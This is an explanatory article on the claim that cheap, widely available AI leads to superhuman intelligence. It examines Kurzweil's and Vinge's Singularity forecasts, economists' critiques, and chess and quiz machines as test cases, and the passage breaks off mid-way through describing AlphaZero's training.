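# Whether widely available AI leads to superhuman intelligence, and the Singularity predictions behind the idea

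## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The idea that widely available artificial intelligence (AI) leads to superhuman intelligence combines two predictions. The first is that a machine ability that costs millions today will soon run on ordinary computers. The second is that later machines will match human intelligence and then far exceed it. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, combined them in a February 2011 letter about Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that month. He drew on his earlier prediction of a Singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond human control or prediction.

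Kurzweil began with the cost of Watson's hardware, which was 90 servers, the kind of computer that fills data centres. By his estimate, price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, was doubling in less than a year, so in about seven years a single server would do the work of all 90. A 90-fold increase takes about six and a half doublings, since six multiply by 64 and seven by 128. He added about three years because a server costs more than a home computer. At one doubling a year, that allows for an eightfold difference in price. Watson's ability would then reach a personal computer around 2021. He expected most people to have it much sooner through the cloud, which lets customers use computers in a company's data centres over the internet.

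A Watson on a desktop in 2021 would be the same program as the Watson of 2011 and would answer quiz questions no better, so Kurzweil needed a further argument to get from a cheap quiz machine to superhuman intelligence. He expected later systems to handle language well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that this would happen in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He thought people would dispute for a while whether a machine had reached the human level, and that by the time they stopped, AIs would already be thousands of times smarter than people.

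Kurzweil's reason for expecting so large a gap appears in *Kurzweil*, an insideHPC news item of January 2011, which quotes it from a piece about Watson's win in a preliminary round. He argues that a computer already stores and recalls a vast body of knowledge accurately, so once it also understands language and recognises patterns as well as a person does, the combination makes it "inherently" far superior to a human. This reasoning doesn't require the machine to redesign itself or many people to own one.

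Other writers of the time mostly discussed the part of the claim about cost. insideHPC said Kurzweil's forecast sounded like "AI in my pocket". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2011 opinion piece in The New York Times, said a private Watson would cost millions and require a room full of hardware. It then cited Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. If the law held, the piece said, "you'll have an app for that". In 2012 TechRadar published *Is artificial intelligence becoming a commodity?*. Commoditisation happens when a scarce, costly capability becomes cheap, interchangeable and available from many suppliers. Steve Furber, a computer engineer at the University of Manchester, told TechRadar that Watson's software had a "specific, impressive, but rather narrow goal".

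### Terms

Furber's "narrow" corresponds to the technical term "narrow AI", meaning AI that performs well on one kind of task but cannot apply that ability to unrelated tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, or superhuman intelligence, far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

That last word has recently acquired a second meaning. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Under that usage any AI product qualifies, even a spam filter. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies went on writing "AI", and that developers still typically use "superintelligence"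 to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Kurzweil's claim concerns superintelligence in the developers' sense.

Much of the AI that people now use is based on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and write answers by predicting one word after another. To train a model, a company runs the text through it on thousands of chips, often for months, and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until the predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. It can happen on the user's device, if the device has enough memory to hold the model, or in the cloud, in which case the device only sends the question and displays the reply. Cheap inference does not make training cheap, so someone who has a copy of an excellent model may still be unable to build a better one.

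### A chain of five links

Put in order, the claim runs as follows.

1. Somebody builds a costly machine with an ability that only people had before.
2. The ability becomes cheap and spreads.
3. Successors improve on the machine.
4. One of them reaches human level.
5. Superhuman intelligence follows.

AI becomes widely available by getting cheaper, but it has to get more general to reach human level. Many people assume it will then go from human level to superhuman by improving itself, and they speak of an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement comes faster than the one before. Evidence that AI is getting cheaper therefore doesn't show that it is getting more general or that it can improve itself.

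No link in this chain guarantees the next. An ability can exist without spreading. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against releasing its model Mythos, warning that people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Anthropic said in June that it had made an equally powerful model available, but only to some customers. An ability can also spread without leading to general intelligence. Pocket calculators have been better than everybody at arithmetic for half a century, and almost anyone can afford one, but a calculator today is no nearer to general intelligence than one from 1976. Successors may improve for decades and still do only one kind of task. A laboratory could also, in principle, build successor after successor up to superhuman level and release none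 of them, in which case the spread of AI would play no part in reaching that level.

Kevin Kelly, a writer who co-founded the magazine *WIRED*, expects AI to become widely available but rejects the idea that this will lead to superhuman intelligence. In a 2014 *WIRED* article, he predicted "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything" and contrasted this with "a Singularitan rapture of superintelligence". Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a former IBM executive, quoted both phrases and agreed with Kelly, viewing AI as a tool.

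The opposing view is that success at one task is no step toward general intelligence, however cheap and widespread the technology becomes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who expects superhuman machines, answered Kurzweil in February 2011 in IEET's *Watson*. He wrote that Watson was a lot closer to a "supercharged search engine" than to a "prototype robot overlord", though he thought its technologies would probably play a part once human-level machines arrived. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success as a step toward the final goal. Kelly (2017) rejects the ideas of general and superhuman AI outright. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, that human minds are specialised, and that a machine built to do everything will be worse at each task than a machine specialised for it. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines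 as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. More recently, the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *AI as Social Technology*, called it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes debate about AI.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called his arguments unconvincing. His point about dimensions, in particular, weakens the case for superintelligence less than it seems to. Even without a single scale of intelligence, one can compare a machine with the best people task by task and call it superintelligent if it does better on nearly all of them. Kelly's better argument is the trade-off between breadth and skill, which bears on the separate question of whether anyone can build such a machine.

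### Three readings of "path"

Widespread access to AI could lead to superhuman intelligence by causing further progress, or it could be only a sign or side effect of progress. If it is a cause, a government that kept AI from most people would delay superhuman intelligence; otherwise, the policy would have little effect.

Kelly gave the causal reading its clearest form, years before he attacked the idea of superhuman AI. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) wrote that people used to assume supercomputers would host the first artificial mind and that smaller ones would later come into the home. He expected it to grow on the web, where a billion people train it by clicking and linking: "The more people that use the web, the more it learns." Use also brings in money, which pays for more improvement, which attracts more use. He made the same point about AI in the 2014 *WIRED* article, which Durusau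 (2014) quotes in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*: "The more people who use an AI, the smarter it gets". If he is right, it matters where the AI runs, because a Watson on a home computer with no connection would teach its makers nothing. Kelly expected people to regard such standalone minds as handicapped. He thought the AI had to be ubiquitous but not necessarily superhuman.

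Kurzweil's letter fits the reading that the spread of AI is a sign of superhuman intelligence to come rather than a cause of it. Cheaper computation both puts Watson on a desktop and lets engineers build something better, so seeing Watson on desktops gives some reason to expect a better system. Kurzweil wrote the letter, which Kelly printed in 2017, after Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He described intelligence as a hierarchy of levels and said that adding each level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Since both do improve exponentially, he expected new levels to arrive at a steady rate. If, for illustration, each level needs ten times the computation of the level below it and price-performance doubles yearly, a new level becomes affordable about every three years and four months. Kelly noticed that this is almost the opposite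 of an explosion, because the effort grows exponentially while the levels are added one at a time.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a more modest claim about the order of events, in a remark that Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. As far as he knew, no novelist had realised that a world of very slightly intelligent machines would almost surely come before a singularity. He imagined millions of people talking, at essentially no cost, to machines that were "0.01% intelligent (say)". Such a world could last a few years or a few centuries, so its arrival doesn't show how soon a singularity would follow. Low prices can also mislead, since a company can cut the price of an old model, or sell it at a loss, without being any closer to a better one.

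If the spread of AI is only a side effect, laboratories build stronger systems for their own reasons and the public gets cheap versions afterwards. Kurzweil's sequence is then no longer interesting, because what happens on home computers follows from what has already happened in the laboratory. Much of what AI executives have written since 2025 comes close to this view.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

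Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission had used the phrase "too cheap to meter" about electricity in 1954. Altman expects the price of intelligence to fall close to the price of the electricity it consumes as machines take over the building of data centres. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about five thousandths of a cent.

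Altman's essay instead attributes progress mainly to AI tools, which already help researchers build better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the full version, AI would build its own successors with little or no human help. He also treats the spread of AI among the public as a partial cause, because AI's economic value has started what he calls a flywheel, leading to more infrastructure, which runs stronger models. But under his closing plan, the world should first solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term, and "then focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". He therefore puts cheap, widely available machines after superhuman ones, whereas Kurzweil's letter puts the cheap machine first.

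Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar promise in *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. He reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", called the improvement slow but undeniable, and said superintelligence was in sight. He gave no example or measurement. Most of the letter is about who should have the technology. Zuckerberg wants to bring a personal superintelligence to everyone, through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasts this with unnamed others who would direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work. He also says that Meta must be careful about what it chooses to open source, that is, to release for anyone to download and run. A person might thus talk to a superintelligence all day without ever having a copy, which is quite different from having Watson on a home computer.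 Both men lead companies that stand to gain if people believe them, so their essays are better evidence of the industry's aims than of what it will achieve.

By the summer of 2026, several executives had moved from predicting the singularity to saying it had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in July, as ABC News reported. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected similar statements from Elon Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who preferred "the foothills of the singularity". The executives were applying a lower standard than Kurzweil's. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, so even an early stage of that process would qualify. Axios also noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure,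 and that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life.

On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman again placed the singularity in the future, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go. Such limits seemed more important to him than a rule that "everybody gets to use the models before we use them for automated research".

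## How did Vinge and Kurzweil arrive at their dates for the Singularity?

The word "singularity" has several meanings, and a date for one may not apply to another. This is partly why Sam Altman could say that humanity was already in the singularity and, months later, that it was on the eve of one.

The oldest meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann said that ever-faster technological progress was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the remark as a colleague of von Neumann's recalled it, but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Kurzweil's definition is close to von Neumann's. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes a future period in which technology changes so fast and so widely that it alters human life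 irreversibly.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "Singularity" a second meaning, a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", because they couldn't write convincingly about characters far cleverer than themselves. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, also compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, but he thinks seeing past it is difficult rather than impossible.

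Others use "Singularity" to mean runaway self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s as an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Kurzweil's curves never do this. He says in his 2001 essay that growth stays finite and only looks vertical to people living through it. An exponential curve has no special point, so getting a date from it requires choosing a threshold first.

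### Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence, his threshold for the Singularity, was created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that such things were thirty years away or less.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that might "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the last depend on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous few decades. He did no calculation in the essay, but he reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.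 That gives 2002 to 2032, nearly the same range as Vinge's.

The participants disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case those computers might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that if the second group was right, the Singularity might never come. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. His date range includes no separate allowance for that delay.

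Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. Engineers would become unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware would level off in the early 2000s. Twelve years later, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios for hardware, the one in which exponential growth lasts long enough.

### Kurzweil's curve

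Kurzweil based his dates on much more arithmetic than Vinge did. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, starts the curve in 1939 and keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045.

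The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, and by then engineers had moved on to the next. Kurzweil therefore expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 without stopping the larger trend. He thought three-dimensional circuits would take over.

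In the essay he turns his law of accelerating returns, by which computers help people to build better computers, into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then

dW/dt = cW,

where c is a constant. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. He then adds that spending on computers also rises exponentially, at some rate k, which gives

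dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W.

Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

Both equations leave out human designers and assume that computation produces knowledge by itself, with a given amount of computation always yielding the same amount of knowledge. If improvements become harder to find, c falls over time and growth can slow down, however much computation goes into the search. Kurzweil's 49 machines are evidence that this hadn't happened by 2001, but they can't show that it won't happen later.

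He fitted the following formula to the data, where P is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ P = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil's curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for the year 2000. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The curve reaches this figure around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, around 2049. These dates are early partly because, from 2000 onward, he counted the simple operations of neural networks, which he assumed were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He estimated that a factor of 100 shifts the dates by about six years.

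The table shows how much these dates depend on the acceleration continuing. All the rows start from the curve's value for 2000, but the doubling time stays fixed in the lower three.

| Doubling time | $1,000 buys one brain | The same, if the brain needs 1,000 times more | $1,000 buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve (keeps shortening) | 2023 | 2032 | 2049 |
| 12 months | 2023 | 2033 | 2056 |
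| 16 months | 2031 | 2044 | 2075 |
| 24 months | 2046 | 2066 | 2112 |

Kurzweil often points out that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter. A thousandfold error equals about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), which shifts the date by about 13 years if each doubling takes 16 months, and by only about eight years on his own curve. Errors in the doubling time matter far more because they add up over every doubling. Raising it from 12 months to 24 delays the machine that matches one human brain by 23 years and the machine that matches all human brains by 56.

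### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil lowered his figure for the brain to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He drew on estimates of the computing needed to imitate particular parts of the brain. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina's image-processing layer with a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that layer, which suggests roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Estimates based on hearing and on the cerebellum were 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be safe. He thought that copying a specific person's mind might take 10¹⁹.

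On the book's chart, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, in 2025. He brought this forward to about 2020 because specialised chips can do repetitive work more cheaply and most computers on the internet sit idle most of the time. He then allowed about another decade for the software, which leads to roughly 2030. He has publicly stood by 2029 as the year when AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him.

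Kurzweil worked out 2045 differently, from the total computing power that the world produces in a year. For the early 2030s, he assumed that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's production would total 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He didn't call this the Singularity, because he thought doubling the world's intelligence was too small a change. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the intelligence created in one year would be a billion times that of all humanity today. He considered that change profound enough and set the date at 2045.

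Nothing in the calculation requires a factor of a billion, and a factor of a million would give an earlier date on the same curve. The date depends even more on how steep the curve is. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, price-performance has to rise by a factor of a billion, or of a million if one counts the specialised chips and idle computers from the start. That takes 20 to 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five to eight months. At one doubling a year, the Singularity would slip to between the early 2050s and the early 2060s.

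Kurzweil's calculation also treats computing power as if it were intelligence. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts breaks the calculation into steps and observes that he doesn't mention software in any of them, although he agrees elsewhere that software must improve a great deal.

### The missing software

Kurzweil said in 2001 that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His main plan for the software was to copy the brain. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially, so researchers would be able to see every connection between neurons, work out what each region does, and write programs that do the same. He thought the most practical scanners would be robots the size of blood cells, travelling through the brain's capillaries. He expected these by around 2030, which might be too late for engineers to use them to meet a 2029 deadline.

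The best-known objection to this plan came in October 2011 from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that software for human-level AI can come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the necessary understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up massively.

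Allen and Greaves doubted that it would, because of a "complexity brake". Computer designers can build on what they already know, but people who study natural systems usually find that each discovery exposes more detail, which calls for more specialists and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Better scanners don't remove the difficulty. Allen and Greaves compared it to understanding bird flight, since a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't show how the parts work together in the air. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the analogy.

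A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book named in the title of Allen's article. Kurzweil said he had written the book partly to answer the charges that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. Years before, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had similarly called software unwieldy and brittle. Kurzweil told Lanier that work on reverse engineering the brain was much further along than most people realised.

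The book answers the question of the brain's complexity mainly by pointing to the small size of the genome. The genes that guide the growth of a brain come to about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive. Kurzweil estimates that they can be compressed to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the program Microsoft Word. A brain contains far more information than that, but much of its structure repeats. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum only once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. Researchers who understand the pattern don't have to study every copy.

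This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain's design is too large to write down, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves, because a short program can still be very hard to find. For example, a password of twenty random characters takes up only twenty bytes, yet nobody can guess it. Kurzweil also concedes that a brain becomes about a billion times more complex than its genome as it interacts with the world, so engineers who built from the compact design would have something like a newborn, which they would then have to teach.

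Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disputed a different premise, that simulating a brain requires a theory of how it thinks. He argued that people can simulate systems they don't understand, so a sufficiently good scan might be enough to run a brain.

Language models have since weakened that premise in a way that wasn't central to either side's case. Engineers trained them on text without first understanding human cognition, and still can't fully explain how the models produce their answers. If Allen and Greaves were right that the brain would stay mysterious, this is now a weaker objection to human-level AI than they thought. But engineers didn't use Kurzweil's brain scans to build these models either. He came closer in a passage of the 2001 essay on other ways to get the software. There he predicted that computers would learn to read in the 2010s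 and that people could then have them read all the world's literature, but he didn't use this idea to calculate a date.

### Cheap computing and the economy

The economist John Quiggin granted Kurzweil's hardware trend and asked what cheap computing would do. In *Singularity draft review*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q (2005), he calculated that a doubling every two years makes computing a thousand times cheaper in twenty. In one possible outcome, computers do mostly what they already do, only very fast and at almost no cost. Computing then becomes a free good, like air, and shrinks to nothing as a share of the economy. In the other, digital technology takes over one industry after another, as it had already done with photography and music, and each begins to improve at the pace of computing. Quiggin's example was communications. Productivity there had grown by 4 or 5 per cent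 a year for decades, but after about 1990 it grew by 70 per cent in the kinds that can be digitised.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how much more people buy when a price falls. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend more on it, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only 50 per cent more, they spend less and the share shrinks. The economy carries on as usual, growing around 3 per cent a year, only if they buy almost exactly twice as much, a balance economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin thought the true elasticity was slightly above one.

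Quiggin also suggested why the economy might stay balanced on that edge. In weather forecasting, he said, steady improvement requires exponential growth in computation. If most valuable problems are like this, each thousandfold fall in the price of computing brings a modest gain. He called such problems "polynomial", and readers corrected him in the comments, since the hard ones are exponential. Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that each level of intelligence takes an exponential increase in computation. Quiggin concluded that the Singularity was still best regarded as science fiction, though he thought even a small probability of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

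Quiggin has now reissued the review twice. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, dated 19 October, Quiggin (2026) says that while looking at a recent debate about AI and growth, he realised he had already sketched the relevant analysis, and AI helped him trace it to 2005. In November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the analysis to tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and sell their models' output. Tokens have become massively cheaper and demand for them is growing fast, but he asks whether it will grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He finds this second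 outcome "a bit more plausible" for now.

Quiggin's argument counts against the idea that low cost alone can bring about a Singularity, but it can't show whether superintelligence is coming. The elasticity of demand depends on what the product can do. People want only so many quiz answers, however cheap, but their demand for a machine that can do any job might be almost unlimited.

William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, turned a similar question into a set of tests. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his model, businesses produce goods with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace labour with information capital.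 If it is below one, labour remains the bottleneck and growth falls back toward the pace of the slow-growing workforce, no matter how good computers get. If it is above one, information capital gradually takes over production, and the economy's growth rate approaches

h + s·(Y/K) − δ.

Here h is the rate at which information capital improves, s the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K the output per unit of capital, and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Y/K grows at the rate h, so growth keeps accelerating. The mathematics is the same as in Kurzweil's double exponential, but Nordhaus shows the economic conditions it requires. In a simulation with improvement of 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years.

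Nordhaus first checked consumer spending, using American data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. The ones whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows growth slightly. Information technology was an exception. Its share rose as its prices fell, consistent with Quiggin's guess. Nordhaus then looked for six signs of a Singularity in production.

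| Sign of an approaching Singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital taking a rising share of income | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
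| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from IT showing up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad increase through 2014 | Negative |

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reported that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. The 2017 draft instead reported three negative results and one ambiguous one.

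The negative results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the United States by the mid-2010s. The waiting times of a century are much less reliable, because Nordhaus got them by extending recent trends at their recent pace, although the process speeds up in his model. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. He calculated that, at its recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. If businesses found it much easier to replace people with software, the share would rise faster and the date would be earlier. His data also come from before businesses had language models. Economic statistics reflect a new machine only once people use it, so a superintelligence inside a laboratory wouldn't affect any of the six tests.

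## What became of Deep Blue and Watson once they were cheap?

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both abilities now fit on a phone, so we can use the two machines to test Kurzweil's sequence by checking how each ability became cheap and whether it led to anything more general.

### From Deep Blue to the phone

A conventional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. The number of positions grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves a turn, where looking four turns ahead means scoring 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means scoring a million.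 Deep Blue relied on speed to handle this, using 480 processors that IBM had designed only for chess.

Hsu (1999), one of Deep Blue's designers, thought its approach could become cheap. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, he wrote that a redesigned chip could search about 30 million positions a second, which might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion. No such chip reached the market. Programmers later beat the world champion with software that ran on ordinary processors and searched far fewer positions.

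| Year | Program and hardware | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, supercomputer with 480 chess processors | 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, one machine with eight processors | About 3 million | Drew 4–4 with world champion Vladimir Kramnik |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, server | About 9.5 million | Beat Kramnik 4–2 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, phone | Usually given as under 20,000 | Scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament with grandmasters |

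The 2002 hardware was a single Compaq machine, as a match photograph from ChessBase, the company that sells Fritz, shows, although Kurzweil has described it as eight personal computers. In 2003, Kasparov drew two matches against programs on servers that anyone could buy. He later wrote that nobody had understood what "a super-grandmaster on your laptop" would mean for professional chess. In 2005, a version of Fritz that came free with a search toolbar drew a single exhibition game with Uzbekistan's champion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*. The 2006 match removed most of the remaining doubt; its result is in FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). A photograph of the computer's screen in ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* shows Fritz running at about a twentieth of Deep Blue's speed.

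The phone's result shows that it could beat grandmasters, but not that it could beat the world champion in a match. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) put its performance at 2938 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, from the makers of the program inside Pocket Fritz, noted that this was higher than Kasparov's best rating. But Kasparov earned his rating over many years, while Pocket Fritz's figure came from one ten-game tournament. Scoring half a point less there would have lowered the figure by about 100.

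### Faster computers or better programs?

Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in chess programs to hardware. Among programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and that differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the differences in strength. However, hardware and software improved together, and programmers often had to change their algorithms to use faster machines. The remaining 12 per cent therefore covers only the software improvements that were independent of computing power.

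Software's contribution looks much larger in tests that limit the hardware. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited how many positions the chess program Stockfish could search until it was no stronger than Kasparov. Hippke estimated that a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994 could have searched that many. Better software had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 100 to 1,000, or about ten years of hardware progress. Hippke simulated the old machine and allowed the program a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in 1994, so the estimate slightly overstates what a home computer of that year could do.

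Albert Silver, a ChessBase writer, had heard two strong players argue that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers were faster. In *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), he tested this by running a new program, Komodo 8, on a phone against a top 2006 program on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, and ChessBase sells Komodo, but winning on hardware that much slower is strong evidence that the software had improved too.

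The phone of 2009 searched roughly 10,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue. The Deep Blue team had estimated that each tenfold increase in speed added 200 rating points, so with Deep Blue's software the phone would have been about 800 points weaker, around the level of a good club player. Home computers still had not matched Deep Blue's raw speed in 2017, when Stockfish searched only 70 million positions a second on a powerful machine. Kurzweil's forecast for Watson counted only hardware. In chess, that method would have left out the better software that did much to make strong play cheap.

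These programs could only play chess. In 2009 a phone could run one that played at grandmaster level, but that program couldn't play draughts. The designers had built knowledge of chess into how the programs scored positions and chose which moves to examine, and that knowledge was useless for anything else.

### AlphaZero learns from its own games

DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaZero, introduced in December 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of a game but no advice on how to play well. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the program relies on a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. For each position, the network gives a probability for every possible move, written **p**, and a prediction of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to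 +1 for a win. The adjustable values start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried. The share of the exploration that each move receives, written **π**, is usually a better guide than **p**, because the search has looked ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's values, θ, to reduce the quantity

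l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those found by the search. The third penalizes extreme values of θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty. The improved network guides the next games, which produce better data for the next round of training.

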